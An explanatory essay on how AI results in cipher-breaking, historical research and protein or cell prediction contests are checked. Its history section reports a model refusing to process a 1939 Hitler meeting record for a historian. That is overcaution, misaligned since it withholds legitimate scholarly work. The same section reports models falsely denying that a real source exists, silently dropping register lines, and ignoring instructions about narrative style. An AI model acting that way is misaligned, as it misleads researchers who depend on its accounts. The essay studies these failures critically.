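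Weierud could tell at once that the solution was right. The search had used only the 14 letters of the crib, which left 68 to test the result, more than three times the unicity distance. The sender had also enciphered the starting position separately in the message's header, and the recovered key gave the correct position. A wrong key would pass that test about once in 17,576 attempts. The uncertain handwriting gave the solver some freedom, but probably not enough to matter. Even a free choice of ten letters would add at most 47 bits to the key and raise the unicity distance to about 36 letters.

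Breen thinks the main breakthrough was noticing all the information available, and Weierud's account largely supports him. In July 2026 Weierud announced that research in the German federal archives, the Bundesarchiv, had turned up collections of radio messages from another station in the same division, including the sender's copy of number 172. People had been trying to break the message since 2005, but they had had this second copy for only about two months when the model used it. The find had already helped people solve another message, from August 1941, that earlier attempts had failed on. CryptoCellar's *German Army Enigma Messages* records that it was first broken on 14 July, after the discovery.

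Part of the model's route to the break remains unclear. Its logs contain the correct reference numbers for two Bundesarchiv volumes, and those numbers aren't on Weierud's site. Weierud, who had spent several weeks on those files himself, couldn't tell whether the model had reached the digitised volumes or found the references elsewhere. According to the log, the model had inspected catalogue records, but the archive's viewer hadn't yet displayed the relevant scans. If that is accurate, the volumes may have contributed little to the break, and the useful documents were probably the ones Weierud had already published.

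Nobody needs to resolve this to believe the solution, since anyone can enter the key into a simulator and type the 82 letters. It matters more to people who want to break the remaining messages. Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma : le message qui résistait depuis 2005 cassé en deux jours* (2026) counted twelve still unbroken after this one. Claude Opus 5 broke another Enigma message the same week, according to Kurfürst's *Kryptologové jsou v šoku. AI vyřešila zprávy z druhé světové války* (2026). Some of the unbroken texts in the July overview have only 55 to 69 letters, which is still well above the about 21 needed to recognise the right answer.

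### When readable text isn't enough

The Cyphral Distich is a harder case to judge. It is two lines of 32 numbers at the end of a book by Sir Thomas Urquhart, a seventeenth-century Scottish writer. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reported that the model appeared to have solved it within a day. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) repeated the news and gave the time as 44 minutes. The first reader to comment linked to a document meant to refute the solution.

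How convincing a solution to the 64 numbers is depends largely on how freely the solver could choose the rule that turns them into letters. If 40 different numbers could each stand for any letter, the key would hold 188 bits and the unicity distance would be about 59 letters, so almost the whole text would be needed to fix the key and almost none would be left to test it. A simple rule that Urquhart had hinted at elsewhere in the book would be far more convincing, even for so short a text. Shannon's formula assumes that the solver knows the type of cipher and lacks only the key. A solver who can also invent the type, or add an exception whenever a word comes out wrong, is choosing from far more keys than the formula counts.

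A long message may also contain parts that are too short to solve. *perwich letter deciphered* describes a letter that a team read with software and a lot of manual work, except for some numbers that stood for people and places. These belonged to a separate code with two numbers for each name, which letter frequencies couldn't help solve. The team could only suggest names that fitted the historical events, and running a program can't settle a dispute about them.

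The formula also works only if the plaintext's language is known. Otherwise, nobody can say how redundant the language is or recognise the plaintext when it appears. Invented words make the problem worse, because any string of letters could be one.

### John Dee's angelic book

All these difficulties arise with *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that the Elizabethan scholar and occultist John Dee wrote down with Edward Kelley in the 1580s. Kelley was a scryer, someone who claimed to see visions, and Dee believed he was receiving a revelation in the language of angels. Readers have long wondered whether the text hides a message. Breen gave the problem to GPT-6 Astra, which concluded that the book contains no code and consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables.

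The model also compared repetition in the text with the dates in Dee's diary. According to its analysis, Kelley grew lazy after a certain date and began repeating himself more. Breen finds this believable, mostly because he already considered Kelley a charlatan.

Unlike the Enigma solution, this answer has no key that anyone can test. Someone could rule out every simple substitution into English or Latin, then try other ciphers known in Dee's time, but there would always be another method or language to consider. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no object of a certain kind exists because they have defined the kind exactly, but nobody has exactly defined everything that could count as a code. In the terms of Bloom's website, the claim is therefore not verifiable, but it is falsifiable. One simple key that turned several pages into sensible Latin would easily refute it.

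The diary evidence makes the verdict more likely but does not settle it. A tired man making up syllables would be expected to repeat himself more and more, but so might a tired man enciphering a real message, if he began to use the same few signs out of habit. The model also had both the text and the diary, so it could have looked for whichever date gave the clearest change. It would have been a better test to choose the date from the diary alone, before measuring any repetition.

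Researchers could test the method on texts whose origin is known. They could mix sixteenth-century ciphertexts with nonsense that volunteers had dictated for hours, and ask a model to tell them apart. A historian could then use the model's error rate to decide how much weight to give a verdict of nonsense. The same test would be useful for the Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book in an unknown script that ranks first on the Scienceblogs list and that some researchers also suspect is meaningless.

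## An anonymous sketchbook of 1808, and the questions historians ask

A key that turns an old cipher into readable German is strong evidence that the solution is right, but most historical questions have no comparable test. In autumn 2026, Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, gave GPT-6.2 Astra the more ordinary historical problem of identifying who had made an unsigned book of drawings. The model named someone in 22 minutes, and Humphries then had to check the answer.

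### The album and the test

The album belongs to Yale University's Beinecke Library, which bought it from an antiquarian bookseller in 2020. It follows a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Of its 84 pages, 34 have drawings or watercolours. The first picture shows the coast of Newfoundland from a passing ship, so the artist had probably just crossed the Atlantic. Most of the pictures have short captions, but only three have dates. The handwriting is distinctive, with long-tailed d's that curl back around the whole word.

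Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, says he came across the album in Yale's catalogue in 2022 and spent many hours trying to identify the artist. He thought it important because it shows places around the Great Lakes that did not survive the next few years. When OpenAI let him test the model before its release, he chose a task he thought impossible, to find the model's limits. He gave the model very little guidance. According to the Polish report *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (GeekWeek, 2026), he directed it to the digitised album and asked it to look for sources.

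Thousands of people travelled that route in the early nineteenth century. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model narrowed them down. Its first clue was in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, who noted on 6 June 1808 that the Viscount of Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. The album has a drawing of Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa, dated 8 June. Chabot (Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot) was a French aristocrat who had served in the British army and spent part of 1808 in Canada.

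That made Chabot a good candidate, but the same dates and places would fit anyone who travelled with him. The model then found a footnote in the historian Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned a diary Chabot had kept on the journey. The diary was on microfilm in a collection of papers connected with the Marquis de Lafayette, with copies at Cleveland State University in Ohio. The model had not read it, but predicted that it would confirm the name.

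Humphries ordered copies. The dates and places matched, and the handwriting looked to him the same as in the captions, though he says he is no expert. The best evidence was the entry for 18 June, when Chabot reached Fort St. Joseph on Lake Huron. He wrote "I made a sketch" and described the view of the fort that appears in the album.

### How much the diary added

The model's pointer to the diary was more useful than the name alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 500 travellers could have made the album, and its dates and places fit one in 50 of the wrong ones. About ten wrong candidates would remain along with the artist, so a random pick would be right about one time in 11. If a layman's comparison of handwriting rules out nine in ten of the wrong candidates, about one is left. If only one wrong candidate in a hundred would have written about sketching the same fort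 from the same spot, the expected number of wrong candidates falls to about 0.01.

Humphries also gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.2, which named Chabot in about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. Both models were right, but someone who had only Fable's answer would have had much less reason to believe it.

The order of events also matters. GPT-6 Astra already had John Dee's diary when it looked for patterns in the angelic book. Here the model named Chabot before anyone compared his diary with the album, so the diary could have contradicted the attribution by placing him somewhere else on 18 June. As a further test, a handwriting specialist could compare the captions with several travellers' diaries without being told which was Chabot's.

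Humphries says the model sometimes writes answers like riddles, which seem wrong at first but turn out to be technically correct. He suspects that OpenAI trained it heavily on tasks with definite answers, such as proofs, and that its prose becomes strange when the evidence is incomplete. He says incomplete evidence would be a warning sign in mathematics but is normal in history.

### Two people who already knew

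In his first post, Humphries wrote that a human probably could not replicate what the model did. The next day he told Business Insider that a person could have done it, but would have had to check each of the hundreds of names mentioned in the documents the model consulted. He doubted that anyone would want to spend years on it, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026). In the headline of Nield's *ChatGPT-6.2 Astra solves a historical sketchbook puzzle* (2026), experts call the puzzle "almost impossible".

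Two people had already solved it. Humphries (2026), in *The Implications of Fast History*, reports that Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, wrote to him after reading the first post. Two years earlier, Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot as the artist while working on a museum exhibit, and Zettek later found the diary. They had not published their findings or put them online.

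Humphries had unknowingly helped to start their search. In January 2023 he sent Parks Canada, which runs the Fort St. Joseph site, a copy of the album's picture of the fort, because few images of it survive and this one labels many of the buildings. A historian at the fort passed the picture on, but Humphries heard nothing after that winter and assumed that nobody had pursued it. He wrote his second post partly to make sure Zettek and Patterson got the credit.

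Their work makes the answer more likely to be right, because they reached the same name without the model. The two investigations aren't fully independent, since both ended with the same diary, but if the name is wrong, three people and two models all made the same mistake.

It also changes what the test shows about the model. Several of Google's apparent successes on the Erdős problems turned out to have older published solutions, which a model might have absorbed in training or found online. The model could not have copied Zettek and Patterson's answer this way, so the case is good evidence that it can do this kind of research, but not that it can find things nobody knows. Humphries had done what he could to choose an unsolved problem by picking one with no solution online, but no literature search would have turned up an answer known only to a museum's staff.

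There is probably a lot of such knowledge. Curators, archivists and local historians identify objects as part of their jobs, and may have no reason to write an article about each one. By contrast, it would be very unusual for a mathematician to settle a well-known conjecture and tell nobody for two years.

Some readers objected that identifying an artist isn't typical of historians' work. Humphries replies that a professional public historian had worked on this question, so it must be typical of at least one kind of historical work. He points out that mathematicians said something similar about the first Erdős problems AI solved. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that AI will succeed at other kinds of historical questions, because those may need to be checked differently.

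### Which text was the source

Historians ask about particular facts, such as which artist made an album or who sent a letter, and the answer is usually a name, date or place. They also ask about transmission, or how texts and ideas passed from one person to another. The answer is then an earlier text, along with evidence that the later writer used it.

Breen tried one such problem with GPT-6 Astra. Isaac Newton, who spent years studying alchemy, had freely translated a passage from a French alchemical text into Latin. The model helped Breen identify the French passage, and as far as he can tell, nobody had identified it before.

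Anyone who reads French and Latin can check this kind of answer by putting the two passages side by side. A free translation won't match word for word, so the reader has to look for features that are unlikely to recur by chance, such as an odd comparison, the same unusual order of steps, or a shared mistake. Newton might instead have used a third text, such as an earlier Latin version of the same work, and ruling that out takes someone who knows what else was in circulation. Finding out whether the identification is new requires a search through the work of Newton scholars, and Breen says only that it seems to be new.

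A model has an advantage in looking for the source. A human scholar would have to suspect that the source was French, then read alchemical books until something sounded familiar. A model that knows both languages can compare a Latin passage with many French ones. As with solving a cipher, checking a possible source takes less time than finding it.

Breen expects the greatest benefit from connecting findings that are known only in separate specialities. The album is a good example. A historian of the fur trade would know Frobisher's diary but might never open Reboul's thesis, and a reader of the thesis would have no reason to think of an album at Yale.

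### Why the First World War began

Historians also try to explain why things happened and what they meant. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 made Germany accept that it and its allies were responsible for the losses of the First World War, and historians have argued about the war's causes ever since. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted to expand and were willing to risk a general war in 1914. One of his main documents was a list of war aims that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, approved that September. Gerhard Ritter and other critics thought German policy had been mainly defensive, and some pointed out that aims drawn up five weeks into a war don't show why it began. In *The Sleepwalkers*, published in 2012, Christopher Clark divided responsibility among several governments.

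Historians can settle many smaller questions within this debate. The documents leave little doubt, for example, that Germany promised in early July 1914 to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, even at the risk of war with Russia. But historians can agree on every document and still disagree about what caused the war. One may call Germany's promise the cause because there might have been no war without it. Another may put more weight on the alliances that turned a regional conflict into a European one.

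New evidence doesn't necessarily help. Historians have disputed whether the chancellor's adviser Kurt Riezler later rewrote his diary entries for July 1914, which survive on loose sheets. Tests on the paper might help to answer this question of identification. But even if all historians accepted the entries as authentic, they would still have to decide how much one adviser's account of his chancellor's mood explains.

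| | Identification | Transmission | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Who drew the album? | Which French passage did Newton translate? | Why did war break out in 1914? |
| Form of the answer | A name | An earlier text | An argument |
| What would settle it | A document by a known writer that matches the album | Parallels that chance or a third text can't explain | Nothing that both sides have agreed on |
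| Who could check | Someone with both documents | Someone who reads both languages and knows related texts | Other historians, often without reaching agreement |

Other historians can still reject bad interpretations. They can show that someone has misquoted a source, ignored an inconvenient one or got the order of events wrong. But they have no way to recognise the right answer among several that pass these tests. A model could write a competent case for Fischer and another for Ritter in a few minutes, but running it a thousand times would not help anyone decide which to believe.

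A model may also favour one kind of story whatever the documents contain. Sanjurjo (2026), in *The Machine’s Silences*, describes asking models to write short lives of prisoners in nineteenth-century Havana, based on the prison's registers. The models kept writing stories of adversity, effort and redemption, even when the researchers told them not to. The registers more often record another offence, a transfer, a fever or a release without comment.

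### Unphotographed pages and missing lines

Those registers also show how much work may come before a model can read anything. They belong to the National Archive of Cuba and fill twelve volumes and tens of thousands of pages. A model can read them only because Yaimara Izaguirre, a historian at the University of Havana, photographed them page by page during an economic crisis with power cuts that lasted for days. Chabot's diary was easier to reach, but Humphries still had to order copies, so the model could not take the decisive step on its own.

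Archives have begun to offer AI assistants that answer questions about their holdings. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi explain that these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches an index of the archive and a language model then writes an answer from the results. If a document isn't in the index, the tool can't use it, and the answer may read just as smoothly.

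The best-known problem is invented sources. Dickinson College's *artificial intelligence or fake intelligence* describes an early case in which ChatGPT wrote a plausible history essay with footnotes to works that didn't exist. More recently, Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, asked Google's Gemini to analyse a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Gemini attributed the passage to a book by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and supplied historical background to match. People also misattribute sources. GeekWeek's report credits the thesis that mentioned Chabot's diary to Humphries instead of Reboul.

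A false denial is harder to catch than an invented reference, which is fairly easy to catch because anyone can look for the document. When Waddington asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938, the answer cited an entry in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which she found was real. In a later session, the answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. She could confirm the entry by reading one page, but someone who had seen only the denial would have had to search the whole diary to refute it. Waddington says that the people who can spot such errors are those who need the tool least, and that she caught this one and others because she already knew the material.

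Waddington also found that models sometimes refused to help. When she gave one the record of a meeting between Hitler and his commanders in November 1939, it identified the title and date, then responded that it couldn't process the document. Historians of Nazism need to read such documents, and mathematicians have no comparable problem. But her tests go back more than two years and cover seven products, so they don't give an error rate for the models of late 2026. She also had successes, such as finding Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known about.

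Jesús Sanjurjo, a historian of slavery in the Spanish Atlantic, has spent much of the past year reading the Havana registers with a model. The model is fast and mostly accurate. When it goes wrong, it usually leaves something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the short line recording that a prisoner died. It rarely invents anything. The remaining text still makes sense, so nobody notices the omission unless they go back to the page.

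Such gaps can distort histories based on the transcription. If 100 of 1,000 prisoners died and the transcription drops a fifth of the lines recording those deaths, a historian will count 80. A man with two offences will look like a first offender if one of them is missing. And if clerks tended to squeeze deaths into the margin, for example, the missing lines would not be a random sample.

Sanjurjo and his colleagues have the same page read twice, without letting either reading influence the other. They also record a confidence level for each piece of information, separate what was on the page from what someone inferred, and preserve every correction. Two readings help most if they miss different things. Suppose the registers contain 10,000 marginal notes and each reading misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent, only about 25 notes will be missing from both readings. But if half the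 missed notes are so faint that every reading misses them, more than 250 will be missing from both, and comparing the readings won't reveal them.

Some documents have a much better check. Before trying the album, Humphries had the model correct an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook against 353 images. The merchant had recorded quantities, prices and totals, so the model could test its reading by doing the sums. Three gallons at 4 shillings and 6 pence come to 13 shillings and 6 pence. A transcription that said eight gallons wouldn't match the recorded total, and one that left out a line wouldn't match the subtotal. The job took a few hours. A prison register has no total that would reveal a missing death, so the same model could transcribe the daybook reliably and the register unreliably, with no difference in how the two transcriptions read.

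### A list of open problems for history

Historians have long had places to post questions. The London journal *Notes and Queries*, founded in 1849, printed factual questions from readers and answers from other readers. But the answers appeared in later issues, so readers had to search the indexes to find out whether a question was still open. In 2014 a group of archaeologists led by Keith Kintigh published something closer to Hilbert's list, with 25 "grand challenges" for their field, including how leaders emerge and why inequality grows. These are questions of interpretation, and the list doesn't include criteria for settling them. Neither the journal nor the list is much like Bloom's website, where each problem has a page and a status.

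An entry for Yale's album on such a site would link to the images and give the dates, the places and a sample of the handwriting. It would list the artist's name as the open question and specify that a good answer needs a document of known authorship, in the same hand, by someone who was in the same places on the same days. It would also list the people already working on the question. Zettek and Patterson could then have posted the name two years earlier, or Humphries could have learned that they were looking. Either would have been useful even if no AI model had ever used the entry.

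A list would also make AI's results easier to judge. Humphries reported a success on a problem he had chosen himself, and nobody knows how many historians have tried something similar, failed and written nothing. Testing AI on a hundred entries like this one would give a success rate. The list would also save AI companies from guessing what historians want to know. Breen wants AI companies and funding agencies to support groups of historians working with the newest models. He thinks these groups would produce many advances, some of them important, and says this wasn't true a year earlier. Such groups would be well placed to write the entries, but somebody would have to pay for checking the answers. A librarian at Yale welcomed Humphries's finding, but the university had done nothing with it when he spoke to Business Insider.

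The main argument against a list is that historians often make progress by changing the question. Clark preferred to ask how the war of 1914 came about rather than why, which shifted attention from guilt to the decisions people made. In a 1977 essay, Joan Kelly asked whether women had a Renaissance. She concluded that they didn't, at least not during the Renaissance, which raised doubts about a period that other historians had taken for granted. A list drawn up in 1950 might have asked when the Renaissance began, and historians could have answered that without considering whether women had one.

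Sometimes events change the questions. In an interview with Adamantidi (2026) in *AI and the Historian*, the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis recalls that when the Cold War ended, he began asking why efforts to predict its end had failed, a question nobody could have listed in 1985. More often, historians change the question while they are reading or writing. *Generative AI and the Work of History* (2025), a sceptical essay, opens with Joan Didion's remark that she wrote entirely to find out what she was thinking. Its claim that generative AI cannot produce new knowledge is hard to defend after the Newton passage and the album. Even so, if a model returns only the answer to the original question, the historian may never discover that it was the wrong question.

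A list could also steer attention towards people who left good records. An entry needs sources that a model can read, and Waddington notes that decisions about what to record and digitise have favoured the West and the English language. Officials in Havana kept their registers to control and punish people. Sanjurjo uses them to recover the lives of prisoners such as Candelario Villafaña, a free Black tobacco grower sentenced in 1836 to two hundred lashes and ten years in a North African outpost. A list of questions that the registers can easily answer would probably start with offences and sentences, because the officials recorded those.

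These objections apply to a list meant to set history's agenda, but much less to one that tracks unsigned drawings and unidentified sources. Working on the second kind of list may also raise new questions. Humphries wanted only a name, but his search led him to about 162 handwritten pages on life in Canada in 1808, along with letters and commercial records about the fur trade. He expects the diary to interest historians of Canada more widely. Few of them could have listed a question about it, because hardly anyone knew it existed.

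## Protein structure prediction as a blind contest

Biologists usually need an experiment to check an answer, and experiments are slow and expensive. For protein shapes, they found a way to check more than a thousand answers with each experiment. In a blind test in 2020, five years before models began solving famous open problems in mathematics, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

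A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues once they are linked together. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Reading the sequence of residues from DNA is quick, but measuring the shape can take months or years. Researchers often use X-ray crystallography, which locates the atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. They also use cryo-electron microscopy, which combines many images of frozen molecules.

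### How a round works

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has taken place every two years since 1994. Teams predict structures that laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but haven't yet made public. According to the rules and timetable that CASP published for 2026, the seventeenth round went roughly as follows:

1. Laboratories offered structures that they expected to finish by September. They had to keep the data out of papers, preprints, conference material and public databases.
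2. Between late April and the end of July, the organisers released the sequences.
3. Teams submitted the positions they predicted for the atoms. Automatic servers typically had three days for each target, and human teams had longer.
4. The laboratories handed over their measurements by 1 September, and independent assessors compared the predictions with them.
5. The organisers posted the results just before a conference in Rome. Teams that hadn't described their methods couldn't give a talk there.

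Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge. They also score the entries blindly, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*.

The measured structures aren't public, so a team can't look them up and a model can't have been trained on them, as it could have been on the forgotten solutions to some Erdős problems.

### The score

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds the percentage of residues that are within 1 ångström of their measured positions. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, then takes the average:

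GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues are about 3.8 ångströms apart, measured between their central carbon atoms. If 60% of residues are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75. The score gives a residue full credit if it is within 1 ångström, three-quarters if it is within 2, half if it is within 4 and a quarter if it is within 8.

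Using several limits keeps one bad stretch from ruining the score. Suppose a model places 90 of 100 residues perfectly but puts the other ten, a loose tail, 30 ångströms from where they should be. Its GDT_TS would be 90, but its root-mean-square distance, a more common measure of error, would be about 9.5 ångströms, which would make the whole model look poor.

As a rule of thumb, according to the protein informatics blog Blopig, a model that scores around 60 has the overall fold right. Above 80, the side chains, which stick out from the main chain, also begin to look right.

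To rank the teams, the organisers convert these scores into z-scores, which measure how far a model is above or below the average for the same target. The procedure in CASP's *TS Analysis* raises very low z-scores to a fixed minimum, which limits how much one very poor prediction can hurt a team's ranking. Because z-scores only measure relative performance, the original scores are needed to judge how good the best predictions were.

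### From 1994 to AlphaFold 2

For most of CASP's history, teams made much better predictions when someone had already measured the structure of a related protein, which they could use as a template. Predictions without a template improved when researchers began comparing versions of the same protein from many species. Two residues that touch each other tend to change together as the protein evolves, so these comparisons give clues about which parts of the chain are close together.

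According to CASP, 2018 was the first year in which teams got the folds of most proteins right. Several groups had started using deep learning to predict which residues touch, and DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored about 70 on average on very difficult targets. For 2020, DeepMind built an entirely different system, AlphaFold 2, a neural network that learned to predict a structure directly from a protein's sequence and known related sequences. Its median score was 92.4, and its z-scores added up to 244.0, compared with 90.8 for the next best group.

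Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, judged that the computed structures rivalled the measured ones and in that sense solved the classical protein-folding problem. Some of the remaining differences between the two may not have been AlphaFold's errors. In another part of the contest, teams tried to improve its models and mostly failed. Many of the apparent errors were in places where a protein had been pressed against its neighbours in the crystal, contacts that a protein floating in a cell doesn't have.

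### Where prediction stands in 2026

After 2020 the contest moved on to harder targets. Many proteins work in complexes, groups of chains that fit together, and predictions of these improved greatly in 2022. By 2024 predicting the folds of single domains, the parts of a protein that fold as a unit, was nearly solved. According to the abstract of *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, teams missed no folds but still had trouble with irregular stretches and with chains that change shape when they bind to others.

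Protein complexes were still difficult to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. The best groups beat the standard versions of AlphaFold partly by generating huge numbers of structural models and choosing among them. But two of the groups that generated the best models were less good at identifying them, so their lead shrank when the assessors counted only each group's first choice. People who sample many answers from a language model have the same difficulty choosing the best one if they lack a reliable way to check them.

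The organisers thought progress had plateaued in some areas, and for 2026 they looked for difficult targets. They probably didn't want structures that AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, could model well. They asked especially for antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise, proteins bound to drug-like molecules, and RNA. Deep learning had usually done no better on RNA in 2024 than older methods, and both failed badly when nobody had measured a similar structure.

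This makes scores hard to compare across rounds, since a lower average in 2026 could reflect harder targets. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. The team ran several prediction programs side by side and selected from their results. But first places only rank teams against each other, so they don't show whether the plateau has ended.

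General-purpose AI agents can now do some of this work too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

### What the success rested on

AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that other people had measured. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, opened in 1971 and held well over 100,000 by 2020. PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB* credits the archive with enabling rapid progress in prediction. Few other parts of biology have decades of results in one place and one format.

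Biologists also agreed on the question: given a protein's sequence, what are the positions of its atoms? The answer is always a list of coordinates, so two teams that disagree can check their lists against the same measurement.

Other people paid for the measurements as well. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that in 2024, 56 laboratory groups from 15 countries provided 101 targets, and 110 research groups made more than 128,000 submissions, or about 1,270 per target. At the $50,000 per laboratory experiment used in the invented example of what checks cost, that would be about $40 per submission. The laboratories were doing this work anyway. For CASP, they only had to share it early and keep it confidential, and in return the organisers invited them to co-author papers.

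The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences sponsors the contest, but in July 2025 Google DeepMind, a past winner, gave a one-time gift to support it for about 12 months, according to a STAT report quoted in a forum post by boboviz (2025). The rule that assessors can't judge a category they compete in matters more when a past winner helps fund the contest.

AlphaFold is good evidence that checking matters, but weaker evidence that problem lists do. CASP's targets form a kind of list, but they are all instances of the same problem, and the organisers replace them every two years. Nobody had to collect and interpret scattered questions, as Bloom did for Erdős's. Biologists had a good check from 1994, but it wasn't enough by itself. It took another 24 years, much more data and better methods before teams got most folds right. The contest showed which methods worked, so biologists didn't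 have to rely on DeepMind's own claims about AlphaFold 2.

Lean can check every proof that a model writes, but CASP tests a method on about a hundred structures, and biologists then trust the method on others. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an atlas of predictions from a program called ESMFold2. Laboratories are unlikely to test most of these predictions, so users depend on the program's estimate of how accurate each one is. CASP also scores such estimates, and has found those that model builders give for their own protein structures consistently reliable.

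### Motion, function and folding

The summary of Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) called AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date, but it left biologists with plenty to do. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's finished shape but not how the chain folds into it, so how proteins fold is still a separate question. Biologists also can't learn everything a protein does from its shape, such as which other molecules it meets in a living cell and what happens then.

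Proteins also move, and some switch between two shapes. If a laboratory has measured only one of them, a model that matches that shape exactly scores 100, even though it doesn't show the other. CASP now has a category for such proteins. When laboratories have measured each shape separately, assessors can score the predictions in the usual way.

Other experiments give only indirect data about a whole population of molecules, so assessors calculate what the predicted shapes would have produced in the same experiment. This is a weaker check, because a team can match the data with the wrong shapes. Suppose an experiment finds that two points on a protein are 30 ångströms apart on average. Every molecule might have them 30 apart, or half the molecules might have them 20 apart and half 40.

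### The Virtual Cell Challenge

CASP inspired the Virtual Cell Challenge, a newer contest about whole cells, according to *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*. Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, wants models that predict how cells respond to changes, partly so that researchers can screen possible drugs on a computer before testing them. Arc Institute (2025) announced the first challenge that June, with a top prize of $100,000.

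Researchers can estimate how active each gene in a cell is by counting the RNA copies made from it. They can also make a gene less active with a technique called CRISPRi and see how the activity of other genes changes. Arc did this for 300 genes, one at a time, across about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells. Entrants got the results for 150 genes to learn from (BiopharmaTrend, 2025). Arc kept the rest as held-out data, used only for scoring, with 50 genes for a public leaderboard and 100 for the final test.

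It combined three measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Differential expression score | Does the model pick the right genes as becoming more or less active? |
| Perturbation discrimination score | Is each prediction closer to its own measured result than to the results for other genes? |
| Mean absolute error | How far off is the predicted activity, averaged over all genes? |

More than 1,200 teams submitted results to Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, and over 300 entered the final. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models had a larger mean absolute error than a baseline that predicted the average cell. This baseline is hard to beat because turning down one gene usually has little effect on most others, so the average is nearly right for most genes, while random noise affects all the measurements. CASP doesn't have this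 problem, because a team that predicted an average shape for every protein would score poorly.

### Better scores without better biology

Arc didn't penalise teams for falling below the baseline, so once a team was below it on mean absolute error, doing even worse didn't lower its score. Teams could then concentrate on the other two measures, and they found they could improve the discrimination score just by making their predictions bigger.

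An invented example with two measured genes, X and Y, shows how. Suppose that turning down gene A raises the activity of X by 4 units and lowers that of Y by 4, while turning down gene B leaves X unchanged and lowers Y by 1. For A, a model predicts +1 for X and −1 for Y, which is the right direction but too weak. If we add up the differences for the two genes, this prediction is 6 units from the true result for A and only 1 unit from the result for B, so it fails the discrimination test. Multiplying the prediction by ten puts it 12 units from the result for A and 19 from the result for B, so it passes, although it is now twice as far from the true result. As a team enlarges its predictions further, their exact sizes matter less, and the score comes to depend almost entirely on direction.

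This trick still requires a model to predict the direction of the changes correctly, but others apparently required less. Shortly before the deadline, gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that some participants had multiplied their scores by transforming the data, for instance by increasing its variance. In some cases, random data transformed this way outscored the top models.

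So entrants could raise their scores without better biology, but the winners did use some biology. Arc argued that teams needed real biological signals to do well on differential expression and reach the top places, and the blogger claudiachu99 also thought the winning methods relied on some biology. But she noted that the top teams hadn't tried to get the sizes of the effects right. The third-placed team had published an analysis of the scaling effect and openly chose its scaling to suit the score. The winners, from BioMap Research, said purely AI-based approaches hadn't consistently beaten statistical baselines, so they added simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data.

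Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes an entry based on a model from 1970. The entry led the leaderboard for a while and finished fifteenth. During the contest, Arc added a comparison of the leading entries on seven measures to award a separate $100,000 Generalist Prize. Turbine's entry ranked among the best in that comparison, and a team from Altos Labs won the prize.

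Arc had kept the test results secret, as CASP does. This stops entrants from copying the answers, but it doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong thing. CASP is better protected against this because its assessors can add new measures when they judge a round, so a team can't rely on tuning its models to one known formula. Protein structures are also easier to score. Biologists broadly agree on what it means for two shapes to be close, but they have several reasonable ways to compare the activity of thousands of genes, and these can rank predictions differently.

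### The 2026 challenge

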